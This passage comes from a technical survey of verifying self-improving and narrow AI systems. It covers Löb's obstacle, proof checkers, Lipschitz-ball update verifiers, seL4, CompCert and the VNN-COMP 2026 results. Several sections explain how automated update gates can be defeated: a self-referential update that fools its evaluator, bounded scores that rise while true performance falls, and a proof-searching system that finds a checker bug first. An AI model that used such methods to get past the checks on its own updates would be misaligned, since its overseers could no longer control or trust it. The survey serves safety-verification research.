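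Some target theorems are easy to prove. The machine might prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time needed to make the change, without calculating the expected utility of either option. But it has to ignore any change it cannot prove is an improvement, because the axioms are too weak or time runs out. Time is a severe limit. The initial searcher gives shorter proof-generating programs more time, and Schmidhuber proves that it is slower than the best of them by at most a constant factor. That constant is 2^100, about 10^30, for a 100-instruction program in a language with only two instructions.

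More recent systems with similar aims use tests instead of proofs. STOP applies a code-improving program to its own source code, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents modify themselves. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that both systems judge each candidate with executable tests.

### Löb's theorem

A proof of the target theorem has to cover everything the replacement will do, including how it later rewrites itself. If the replacement will also act on proofs, the machine may have to prove in advance that whatever the replacement proves is true. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem makes this difficult.

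Let T be a theory that includes arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check, and write □S for "T proves S". Löb's theorem is that if T proves □S → S, then T proves S. So T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when it also proves S.

The derivation uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. If T proves A, it also proves □A. T proves that if □(A → B) and □A hold, then □B holds. T also proves that □A implies □□A. Suppose that T proves □S → S.

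1. By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is a statement L for which T proves that L is equivalent to □L → S.
2. T can reason about what follows from □L. If □L holds, then □(□L → S) holds by step 1, and □□L holds by the third condition. Together they give □S. So T proves □L → □S.
3. Since T also proves □S → S, it proves □L → S.
4. By step 1, this is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. By the first condition, T then proves □L. Together with step 3, this proves S.

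Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it is to build a successor that follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs. The agent cannot predict which actions the successor will choose, so it must prove in T that, for every action b, if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe. But if T proves this, Löb's theorem implies that T proves every action safe, including turning both lights green. A reliable theory therefore cannot prove it.

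Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this *Löbian obstacle* in a 2013 paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They call agents that approve successors much like themselves *tiling* agents, because the pattern repeats. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2015) studied *Vingean reflection*, the wider problem of trusting a successor whose reasoning one cannot follow in detail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to outlining a plan and trusting one's future self to work out the rest.

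The successor may still be safe despite this obstacle, and people who accept a theory stronger than T may be able to prove that it is. The obstacle doesn't affect successors whose safety rests on something simpler than provability. For instance, T can prove that every controller passing the text search described earlier is safe, because that proof doesn't rely on T being reliable.

### Ways round the obstacle

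One response is to let each generation reason in a weaker theory than the one before. A theory can prove that a sufficiently weaker theory is reliable, so the first agent can approve the second, and the second can approve the third. But if the first agent starts ten levels up, the sequence has no weaker theory left after ten replacements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue forever. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), each agent in these sequences can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of reasoning power. However, *Embedded Agency* notes that the results on Vingean reflection cover only limited kinds of decision-making, such as accepting any option above a set threshold.

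A second option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proves that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential statements, and constructs two weaker logics that avoid the problem. Agents could also rely on probabilities, though even a high probability is not a proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* likewise replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust over a limited period.

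The simplest solution is to let the successor act, or replace itself with a new version, only after a small checker that nobody may modify has verified a proof that doing so is safe. This avoids Löb's theorem because a particular proof that b is safe is enough to establish that b is safe, so the agent doesn't need the general claim that all such proofs are reliable. Its designers must still trust T, as they must for any proof in T. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes a similar restriction for self-modifying machines, which limits the parts of their source code they may rewrite.

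If the checker stays unchanged, the system can rewrite everything else, including its methods for finding proofs. A broad language model could write the updates, because the check doesn't depend on how the model arrived at them. But the system can never adopt a better theory or correct a mistaken specification by itself. A bug in the checker, like those in Lean's kernel, also remains until people fix it, and a system that searches hard for proofs might find the bug before they do.

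### Gates that run tests

Many self-improving systems use test suites or automated reviewers as gates for updates. Moser and colleagues' impossibility theorem from the previous section applies to any such gate that always finishes running, and their proof constructs an update that defeats the gate.

Suppose that a program is good if it outputs 1 on input 0, and that the current program p outputs 0. The candidate q contains its own text and the gate's code. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if the gate rejects. The gate is therefore wrong either way, because it accepts a bad program or rejects a good one. Moser and colleagues regard this as the formal counterpart of a system that learns to exploit its evaluator. For safety, rejecting q is the less serious error, because the gate misses only an improvement that was built to make it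 fail.

Moser and colleagues also prove that no program can always find an improvement among many proposals, a task that might seem easier than judging all of them correctly. Suppose the list of proposals contains a candidate q followed only by copies of p. This time q runs the search program and outputs 0 if the search selects q, and 1 otherwise. If the search selects q, it has selected a bad program. If it doesn't, q is the only improvement on the list and the search has missed it.

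The theorem also applies to gates that use randomness. Suppose a gate flips coins, always stops, and is wrong with probability at most 1/3 on every update. An ordinary program could simulate every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would never be wrong, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an attacker to write q, but q still exists. The theorem covers only fully automatic procedures, so it does not apply to gates that consult a person, but that is no evidence that the person will judge correctly.

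The problem disappears if the gate only has to compute a *bounded score*, which counts what a program does within T steps, because the gate can run each of the finitely many proposals for T steps. The self-referential candidate would have to run the gate, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

However, a rising bounded score can hide falling performance. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates to show this. With ten tasks, it goes as follows:

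| Version | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one task faster and breaks another that the gate already counted as a failure. The gate accepts every update, and after five of them the true score has halved. In general, 2k tasks allow k such updates, which together raise the bounded score to k and halve the true score. This requires no self-reference or attacker. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

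This example is constructed, so it doesn't show how often such drift occurs. But Pu and colleagues cite research by Song and colleagues (2026) in which acceptance scores could rise while correctness by external measures fell. A proven invariant can't drift this way, because every version must fully meet the same specification.

### How much a fallible gate can accept

Arsenios Scrivens studies gates that sometimes make mistakes, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth update if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the *true positive rate*) the probability that it accepts the update if it is safe. Scrivens requires two conditions:

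$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n=\infty.$$

The first condition limits the total risk. A constant error rate of 1% violates it because the sum of the error rates grows without limit. The second condition excludes gates that stay safe by eventually accepting almost nothing.

A classifier bases its decision on some measured features of an update. If safe and unsafe updates can have the same features, accepting more safe updates means accepting more unsafe ones. Scrivens uses a standard inequality to show that

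$$\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C\cdot\delta_n^{\beta},$$

where C and β depend on how much the two groups overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. If δₙ shrinks like 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, one can choose β so that the sum of the true positive rates is finite as well, and the two conditions conflict. Scrivens acknowledges that they can both hold if δₙ shrinks more slowly, for instance like 1/(n ln² n).

Scrivens calculates the exact limit for a million updates. The features of safe and unsafe updates follow normal distributions one standard deviation apart, and the error rates add up to 1, so the best choice is δ = 10⁻⁶ at every step. For these distributions, C is about 2.7 and β can be 2/3, so the inequality limits the true positive rate to 0.027%. The exact maximum is about 0.0087%, so the classifier would accept only about 87 of a million safe updates. Even then, if all million updates were unsafe, the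 classifier would have only about a 37% chance of rejecting them all.

Scrivens compares this with a verifier that never accepts an unsafe update and accepts about 500,000 safe ones, assuming that it accepts half of all safe updates.

### Updates inside a ball

Scrivens proposes a verifier that accepts new parameters if they are close enough to a version known to be safe. The verifier uses a safety margin m and a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how much the behaviour can change for a given change in the parameters. Any version within the ball of radius r = m/L around the known safe version is then also safe.

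One experiment used a motion controller with 240 parameters that had to avoid obstacles. L was 13.75, so moving the parameters by a distance of 0.01 could shift the controller's path by at most 0.1375. The reported radius was 0.0208, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.286:

$$r=\frac{m}{L}=\frac{0.286}{13.75}\approx 0.0208.$$

Inside the ball, the path shifts by less than 0.286, too little to reach an obstacle. All 200 versions that Scrivens tested inside the ball were safe. The guarantee covers the listed combinations of starting point and target, not every route the controller might take.

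The ball escapes the limit on classifiers because it uses more information. The limit assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap in the features the gate measures, but the verifier measures all the parameters, and no set of parameter values is both safe and unsafe. Scrivens suggests that the ball escapes because it uses proof, but the ball is a yes-or-no rule that anyone could program a classifier to apply.

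Scrivens also tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The updates could change only 147,456 parameters added to the model. An update counted as safe if the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value of 16.3 after fine-tuning. This requirement guards against a collapse in performance, but it doesn't cover whether the model would, for example, help someone commit a crime.

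All 50 versions tested inside the ball met the requirement, and the true positive rate was 35.2%. But this guarantee is conditional on an estimate of L, which Scrivens made from 100 random changes and multiplied by five as a precaution. Random trials can miss the direction in which a model changes fastest. Scrivens reports unconditional guarantees, based on calculated limits, only for systems with up to 17,408 parameters.

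The GPT-2 radius of 2.53 also differs from m/L, which is about 97 (the margin of 16.31 divided by the estimated L of 0.168). Scrivens capped the radius at half the length of the original parameter vector, so the experiment tested only a small central part of the ball the formula allows. Eight of 100 versions outside the capped ball were unsafe. If any of those were within 97 of the original parameters, the estimate of L was too low to be valid at that distance.

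Staying inside the ball limits improvement, because even after half a million accepted updates the system must remain close to the same starting point. Using a calculated limit on L, Scrivens finds that the ball has room for about 3.5 training steps for GPT-2 and 2.3 for Qwen-7B, a larger language model. To go further, the system needs a new ball around its current version, which means verifying that version and measuring its margin again. The weight intervals of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues impose a similar limit.

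### A controller that keeps learning

In safe adaptive control, the proof covers the learning process itself. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, considers a controller that starts with a set of possible models of its machine. The controller may change its behaviour as data arrive, but its probability of breaking a safety limit within T steps must not exceed a fixed bound, which can be zero, under every model in the set.

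The controller gives up some reward to stay safe while it learns. This loss, called *regret*, is measured against an ideal safe controller that knows the right model from the start. In Saligrama's braking example, braking as hard as possible is always safe and also provides the data the controller needs. Its total regret grows no faster than a constant times √(T log T). Ignoring the constant, this bound is about 300 for 10,000 steps and 3,700 for a million, so the bound on average regret per step falls from about 0.03 to 0.004. The controller is narrow in the everyday sense, and it can keep learning without losing its guarantee.

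However, learning safely is not always possible. In another of Saligrama's examples, a device earns a reward u at each step. A healthy device uses none of a fixed heat reserve d, while a worn one uses θu² of it at each step. The controller can observe wear only through noisy measurements, which are more informative when u is larger. Until the controller is confident that the device is healthy, it has to keep the total of u² below d/θ, which also limits how much it can learn.

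For example, let θ = 1, d = 8, the maximum u be 1 and the noise have a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 steps, a healthy device at full power earns 1,000, but a controller that has to allow for wear can earn only about 89. Saligrama allows a violation probability of 1/T², which is one in a million here. By his bound, the probability that a controller switches to full power on a healthy device is then at most about one third. Over a million steps, the allowed violation probability is one in a trillion, and the bound falls to about one sixth. Waiting doesn't help because the safe experiments provide a fixed total amount of evidence, while the amount required grows with T.

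### What each design gives up

Each of these designs restricts which changes a system can make, slows them down or weakens the guarantee.

| Design | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Every rewrite raises expected utility, if the axioms are true | Slow proof search; no rewrite without a proof |
| Proof-carrying updates with a fixed checker | Every version meets the specification | No changes to the checker, theory or specification; safe updates without a proof are lost |
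| Successors with weaker theories | Each agent can prove its successor safe | Reasoning power falls, except in special constructions |
| Probabilistic trust | Successors are probably reliable | No certainty |
| Tests with a time limit | Exact score for the tested behaviour | No protection against anything that happens later |
| Classifier with a shrinking error rate | Limited total risk | Rejects nearly all safe updates if safe and unsafe ones overlap |
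| Lipschitz ball | Every version in the ball is safe, if L is valid | Little room to change without verifying again |
| Safe adaptive control | Safe under every model considered | Lower performance, sometimes permanently |

A developer can combine these designs, because safety and usefulness don't need the same standard of evidence. A gate could require a proof that an update preserves the safety invariant, but only a good test result as evidence that the update improves the system. Drift of the kind Moser and colleagues describe could then still make the system worse at its work, but no sequence of accepted updates could break the invariant.

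## How far narrow systems can be verified in practice

Updates that carry proofs need a first version that someone has already proved safe. Such proofs exist for some systems that are narrow in the everyday sense. Engineers have proved programs of about ten thousand lines correct by hand, and automatic tools now prove properties of neural networks with millions of parameters. Proofs about programs usually cover everything the program can do, but most proofs about networks cover only small changes to particular inputs.

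### Software proved by hand

An operating system's *kernel* controls the processor and memory and keeps other programs apart, so an error in it can undermine every program on the machine. Early proofs covered tiny kernels. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) describes one called Kit, which had about 300 lines of machine language. The best-known verified kernel, seL4, has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

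The seL4 proof works by *refinement*. The developers wrote an abstract specification of what each operation must do, leaving out most details of how. They then used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that every step of the C code corresponds to a step the specification permits.

An abstract specification of the crossing could have just two variables, the colours of the lights, and permit three steps: turning one light green when both are red, turning both red when one is green, and changing nothing. The turn-taking controller also stores a turn and a counter, but if we ignore these, each pass through its loop is one of the permitted steps. A single proof that permitted steps never lead to two green lights therefore applies to every controller that refines the specification.

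*Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) reports that the proof of the seL4 kernel took about 11 person-years and some 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or roughly 20 lines of proof for each line of C. The proof rules out crashes, buffer overflows and memory leaks in the kernel. According to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015), the developers found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 by testing and 144 during verification.

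According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), later proofs extended the guarantee from the C code down to the machine code and showed that the kernel enforces its access rules and blocks forbidden flows of information. *QED at Large* (2020) describes further work on guaranteed deadlines for the kernel's operations, which real-time systems need.

The seL4 proofs leave out most of an operating system. Device drivers, file systems and much of the memory management run outside the kernel as ordinary programs. The kernel can stop a faulty driver from overwriting another program's memory, but it can't stop the driver from losing the data the driver handles. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware worked correctly.

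A proof about C code is of little use if the compiler introduces errors when it translates the code into machine code. Xavier Leroy's CompCert compiler has a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of programs written in a large subset of C. If the C version of the traffic controller never turns both lights green, neither does the machine code that CompCert produces from it.

CompCert has one task, but its inputs are programs in a language that is Turing-complete if memory is unlimited. By Rice's theorem, no compiler can determine in general what these programs will do. CompCert doesn't have to, because it only translates each instruction into code with the same effect. A single proof therefore covers every program it compiles.

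A faulty program remains faulty after a correct translation, and the correctness proof for the C compiler CompCert did not originally cover every part of the compiler. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other C compilers with randomly generated programs and found bugs in all of them. The bugs they found in CompCert were in the unproved parts.

### Proofs written with AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) predicted that AI would make such proofs much easier to produce. They divided the work into four tasks: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. People would control the specification, with help from AI, and AI would do the other three tasks. The program that checks the proofs can be small, and Tegmark and Omohundro mentioned one with 300 lines of Python.

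AI systems were doing some of this work by 2026. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports using generative AI to formalise its mathematical proofs in Lean. Another team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write Vibecheck, a neural network verifier, in two months. It came second of 13 tools in a 2026 competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

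Neither example measures how much AI would reduce the 11 person-years that seL4 took. They also require different kinds of trust. Lean checks each step of a proof, so we don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. Nobody has proved Vibecheck itself correct, so a bug could make it certify a network that violates the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro thought the inner workings of neural networks were too messy, so they did not expect the systems deployed with proofs to be neural networks. They suggested extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code with a proof. Most researchers who verify AI systems instead work on the trained network itself.

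### A network with two units

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, that computes

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1+h_2.$$

The specification is that y never exceeds 2. Testing can't establish this, because there are infinitely many possible inputs.

*Bound propagation* computes limits for each unit from the limits of the units before it. Its simplest form is the interval method that Agarwal used. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. So does h₂, which means y is at most 4. This limit is correct but too weak to prove the specification. h₁ can reach 2 only if x₂ is 1, and h₂ can reach 2 only if x₂ is −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once. The method misses this because the intervals do not record that both units depend on x₂.

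Better methods keep part of this information by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For any z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1. Using this limit for both units gives

$$y\;\le\;\Big(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1\Big)+\Big(\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1\Big)=x_1+2\;\le\;3.$$

The two occurrences of x₂ cancel, which improves the limit from 4 to 3.

Other tools use *zonotopes*. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reached from a centre by moving along several fixed directions, each by an independent amount between −1 and 1. Here the method encloses y in 1 + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/2, where e₁ is the input x₁, and e₂ and e₃ allow for the error in approximating the two units. e₁, e₂ and e₃ can each be at most 1, so the limit on y is again 3.

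We can prove that y is at most 2 by splitting the problem into cases according to which sums are positive. The network is linear in each case, so its maximum is easy to find.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Output y | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Positive | Not positive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Not positive | Positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Not positive | Not positive | 0 | 0 |

*Branch and bound* combines the two ideas and splits only where the bounds are too weak. We first split on whether x₁ + x₂ is positive. If it isn't, h₁ is 0, and the line for h₂ gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which proves the specification for the table's last two rows at once. If it is, the line for h₂ gives only y ≤ 3, so we have to split again on x₁ − x₂, which makes three cases in total instead of four.

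Splitting k units can produce up to 2^k cases, so the method can take exponential time, as expected for an NP-complete problem. In practice, many units don't need splitting. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, neither sum can be negative. Both units are then *stable*, and y is 2x₁. The smaller the range of inputs, the more units are stable, which is one reason researchers often verify only small changes to an input.

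How a network is written affects how hard it is to verify, as it did for the two traffic controllers. The tool Relusplitter rewrites networks to have fewer stable units while computing the same function. In the 2026 competition, two tools solved all 120 problems in a set that included networks rewritten this way, while PyRAT solved 78%.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) write in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard implementations of bound propagation have to fit a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounding lines on a single graphics processor. They adapt techniques from training large models to spread this data over several processors.

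### Aircraft collision avoidance, 2017 and 2026

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its large table of advice. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs that describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. Each network's five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

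In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an algorithm for verifying such networks, together with ten specifications. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints. It first allows a unit's output to differ from the ReLU of its input, then repairs these mismatches one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only if repeated repairs fail. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

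The 2026 competition used the same networks and specifications, which make 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools solved all of them, proving 139 specifications and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The competition also included 50 new problems about whether the networks' scores change in a consistent direction, and four tools found a counterexample for every one.

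### The 2026 competition

The competition has grown quickly. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 sets of problems in the main track, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 sets, containing 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with bounding lines whose slopes it adjusts to each problem. It solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

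These are its results on some of the sets:

| Network | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
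| Image classifier, VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The overall figure of 94% applies to these problem sets, not to networks in general. Almost a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the figure falls to 91%. The teams could adjust their tools to the problem sets, but some proposers had removed problems that were too easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses bound propagation but never splits cases, still solved 46%. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs.

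The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications, though some of them allow changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers have about two thousand times fewer parameters, but α,β-CROWN failed on 77 of their 200 problems.

One set of 100 problems encodes logic puzzles with up to 100 variables as networks, using the construction from the proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. Four tools solved all 100. An NP-hard class of problems can therefore include many that current tools solve easily.

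### When verifiers are wrong

A verifier is only useful if it is sound, and the competition also tests this. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer in the main track. Agate gave 955, mostly because of a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum 58. The winner gave one, in a set that the winner's own developers had designed to contain hard-to-find counterexamples.

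These totals combine false proofs with faulty or missing counterexamples. Counterexample errors are less dangerous, because anyone can run the network on the proposed input and check whether the output violates the specification. False proofs are harder to detect. If nobody knows the right answer in advance, the organisers discover one only when another tool finds a valid counterexample.

The tool SobolBox may report a proof after an intensive search finds no violations. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". They count as correct unless another tool refutes them, and SobolBox received credit for 204 of them.

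A tool named ACT marked all 200 vision transformer specifications as proved, compared with 123 for the winner, but this is weak evidence that all 200 hold. The people who proposed this set had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other sets.

Rounding is another difficulty. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a deployed network rounds the result of every operation. If its output is very close to the limit, exact and rounded arithmetic may give different answers. In 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the required output by up to 0.0001, but did not use them to penalise a tool that had claimed a proof.

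This appears to have happened in a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and PyRAT reported 17 counterexamples, for a total of 51, so their results must conflict on at least one problem, yet neither tool received a penalty.

Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. This would apply the idea of proof-carrying code to the verifiers.

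### Certified robustness

Most of the image problems concern *local robustness*. Take an image x that the network classifies correctly, and let ε be the largest permitted change to any pixel value. The specification requires the network to give the same answer for every image x′ that satisfies

$$|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every pixel value } i.$$

If colour values range from 0 to 255, an ε of 2/255 allows each value to change by up to two steps, which is usually invisible. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and on which a verifier has proved it robust.

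Researchers get the best results by training networks to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report figures for six recent networks trained this way. The verifier α,β-CROWN checked each network on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The images come from CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in 10 categories, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
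|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Training a network for verification reduces its accuracy, and the loss grows steeply with the size of the image changes the proof must cover. Ordinary classifiers can get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images right. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 of each pixel's range classifies 57% of unaltered images correctly and can be proven robust on only about a third of all images.

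The first two rows also show the effect of limited computing time. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier timed out on 14.3% of its images. If all of those are robust, its true robust accuracy is 74.6%, while the standard network's cannot exceed 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust.

A certified accuracy of 66% means that, for 66% of the test images, the network has been proved to classify the image and all images very close to it correctly. The proofs don't cover a new photograph or the same object from another angle, so the figure doesn't measure the network's general reliability. Some researchers have tried to verify more natural changes, but only over tiny ranges. In one set of problems about indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. The best tools proved 93 of 100 such specifications.

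The three traffic-sign classifiers in the competition show that a network can be accurate without being robust. They recognise between 82% and 96% of German road signs, and their weights take only two values, apart from a few real-valued parameters in two of the networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 specifications, and no tool proved that any of the specifications held.

The proofs for the sentence classifiers are even less directly related to the task. One classifier is meant to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human, and the other to recognise medical questions. A separate language model, which the proof doesn't cover, turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and these are the classifier's only input. The specification covers a box that contains the numbers for one sentence and several paraphrases of it. A proof for the whole box doesn't cover a paraphrase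 whose numbers fall outside it, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

### Controllers in a loop

The ACAS Xu proofs concern one piece of advice at a time. None shows that two aircraft will not collide, because that depends on how the aircraft respond and what the network advises next. A proof about this *closed loop* of advice and response needs a model of the aircraft and their surroundings as well as the network.

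One approach is to calculate every state the machine can reach within a given period. The tool CORA can do this, for example to check that a car keeps a safe distance. The calculated set must include everything that could happen, so approximation errors can build up from one step to the next, which makes long periods difficult to verify.

Another approach avoids a time limit by proving an invariant. Let π be the controller, and let f(x, π(x)) be the state that follows x. Researchers train a second network B to act as a *safety certificate*, and the verifier must prove two conditions for every state x in the permitted range:

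$$B(x)\ge0\;\Rightarrow\; x \text{ is within the safety limits},$$

$$B(x)\ge0\;\Rightarrow\; B\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)\ge0.$$

By induction, a machine that starts in a state where B is not negative stays within the safety limits forever. The reasoning is the same as for the traffic lights, except that the invariant comes from training and an automatic tool checks it.

The verifier treats the controller, the model of the machine and B as a single network. The competition had 12 problems of this type, drawn from control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all of them, proving six certificates valid and finding violations in the other six, so training alone doesn't guarantee a valid certificate.

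A third set of problems concerns *stability*, meaning that the machine returns to a desired state after a disturbance. Here the trained function V works like a measure of energy, and the controller has to reduce it at every step. The set has 80 problems about a simplified drone that moves in a vertical plane, each covering a randomly chosen range of values of V. Two tools proved the condition for 68 problems and found violations in the other 12. The next-best tool solved 9.

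All these results depend on the model f. For the drone, f is a small neural network that approximates the equations of motion, so the proofs concern the approximation. Verifying a controller that uses a camera also requires a model of what the camera will see. For a system that steers aircraft along a taxiway, researchers trained a network to generate camera images from the aircraft's position, its direction and two numbers that represent changes in the environment. The generator and the controller together form a network with only four inputs. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, 59 of them with proofs. Those proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. They also compare the controller with a simpler linear model and do not directly establish that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

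### How far transformers have been handled

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as still at "a very early stage". One reason is that attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and straight-line bounds on a product can be very loose.

Suppose that q and k both lie between −1 and 1. Their product is never more than either of two linear expressions:

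$$qk\le q-k+1,\qquad qk\le k-q+1.$$

If q is 1 and k is −1, the product is −1. The first expression gives a limit of 3, and the second gives exactly −1. The results are reversed when q is −1 and k is 1. Taking the smaller limit would always be best, but the minimum of two linear expressions is not linear, and considering both expressions for every multiplication would create exponentially many combinations.

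Liu and colleagues write the minimum of two expressions, a and b, as a − ReLU(a − b). This lets them apply existing methods for ReLU units and choose good bounding lines for each multiplication. They tested the method on ten models that classify text as positive or negative rather than generate it. The largest was TinyBERT, a compact language model. On most of the 1,400 problems, the new method gave tighter results than the best previous one. The specifications allow small changes to the numbers that represent chosen words, as a rough stand-in for replacing those words with synonyms.

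The vision transformers in the competition are also much simpler than those used in practice. They have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Researchers can so far verify only parts of language models that write text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates certified bounds for the attention in the first two layers of GPT-2 on five text samples. Researchers also substitute networks that are easier to interpret for parts of a language model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* calculates how far the substitute's output can differ from the original's, for components of GPT-2 and of larger models such as Llama 3.2 1B.

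The paper proposes extending such results to a whole model one block at a time. For each block, a verifier would prove that every input in one box leads to an output in another. If each block's output box fits inside the next block's input box, the proofs combine into one for the full model. In the paper's experiments, the boxes do not yet fit. For one layer of GPT-2, the input box is five times too small. Enlarging it would loosen the bounds on that block's output, and the next block's input box might then have to grow too. Even a complete proof would show only that the substitute behaves like the original within those boxes, not that either is safe.

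Questions about texts of any length are even harder to answer. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that answering them can require exponential memory in the worst case, but current tools already fail on a single pass over a short text because the bounds they compute become too loose.

### Routine, costly and unavailable

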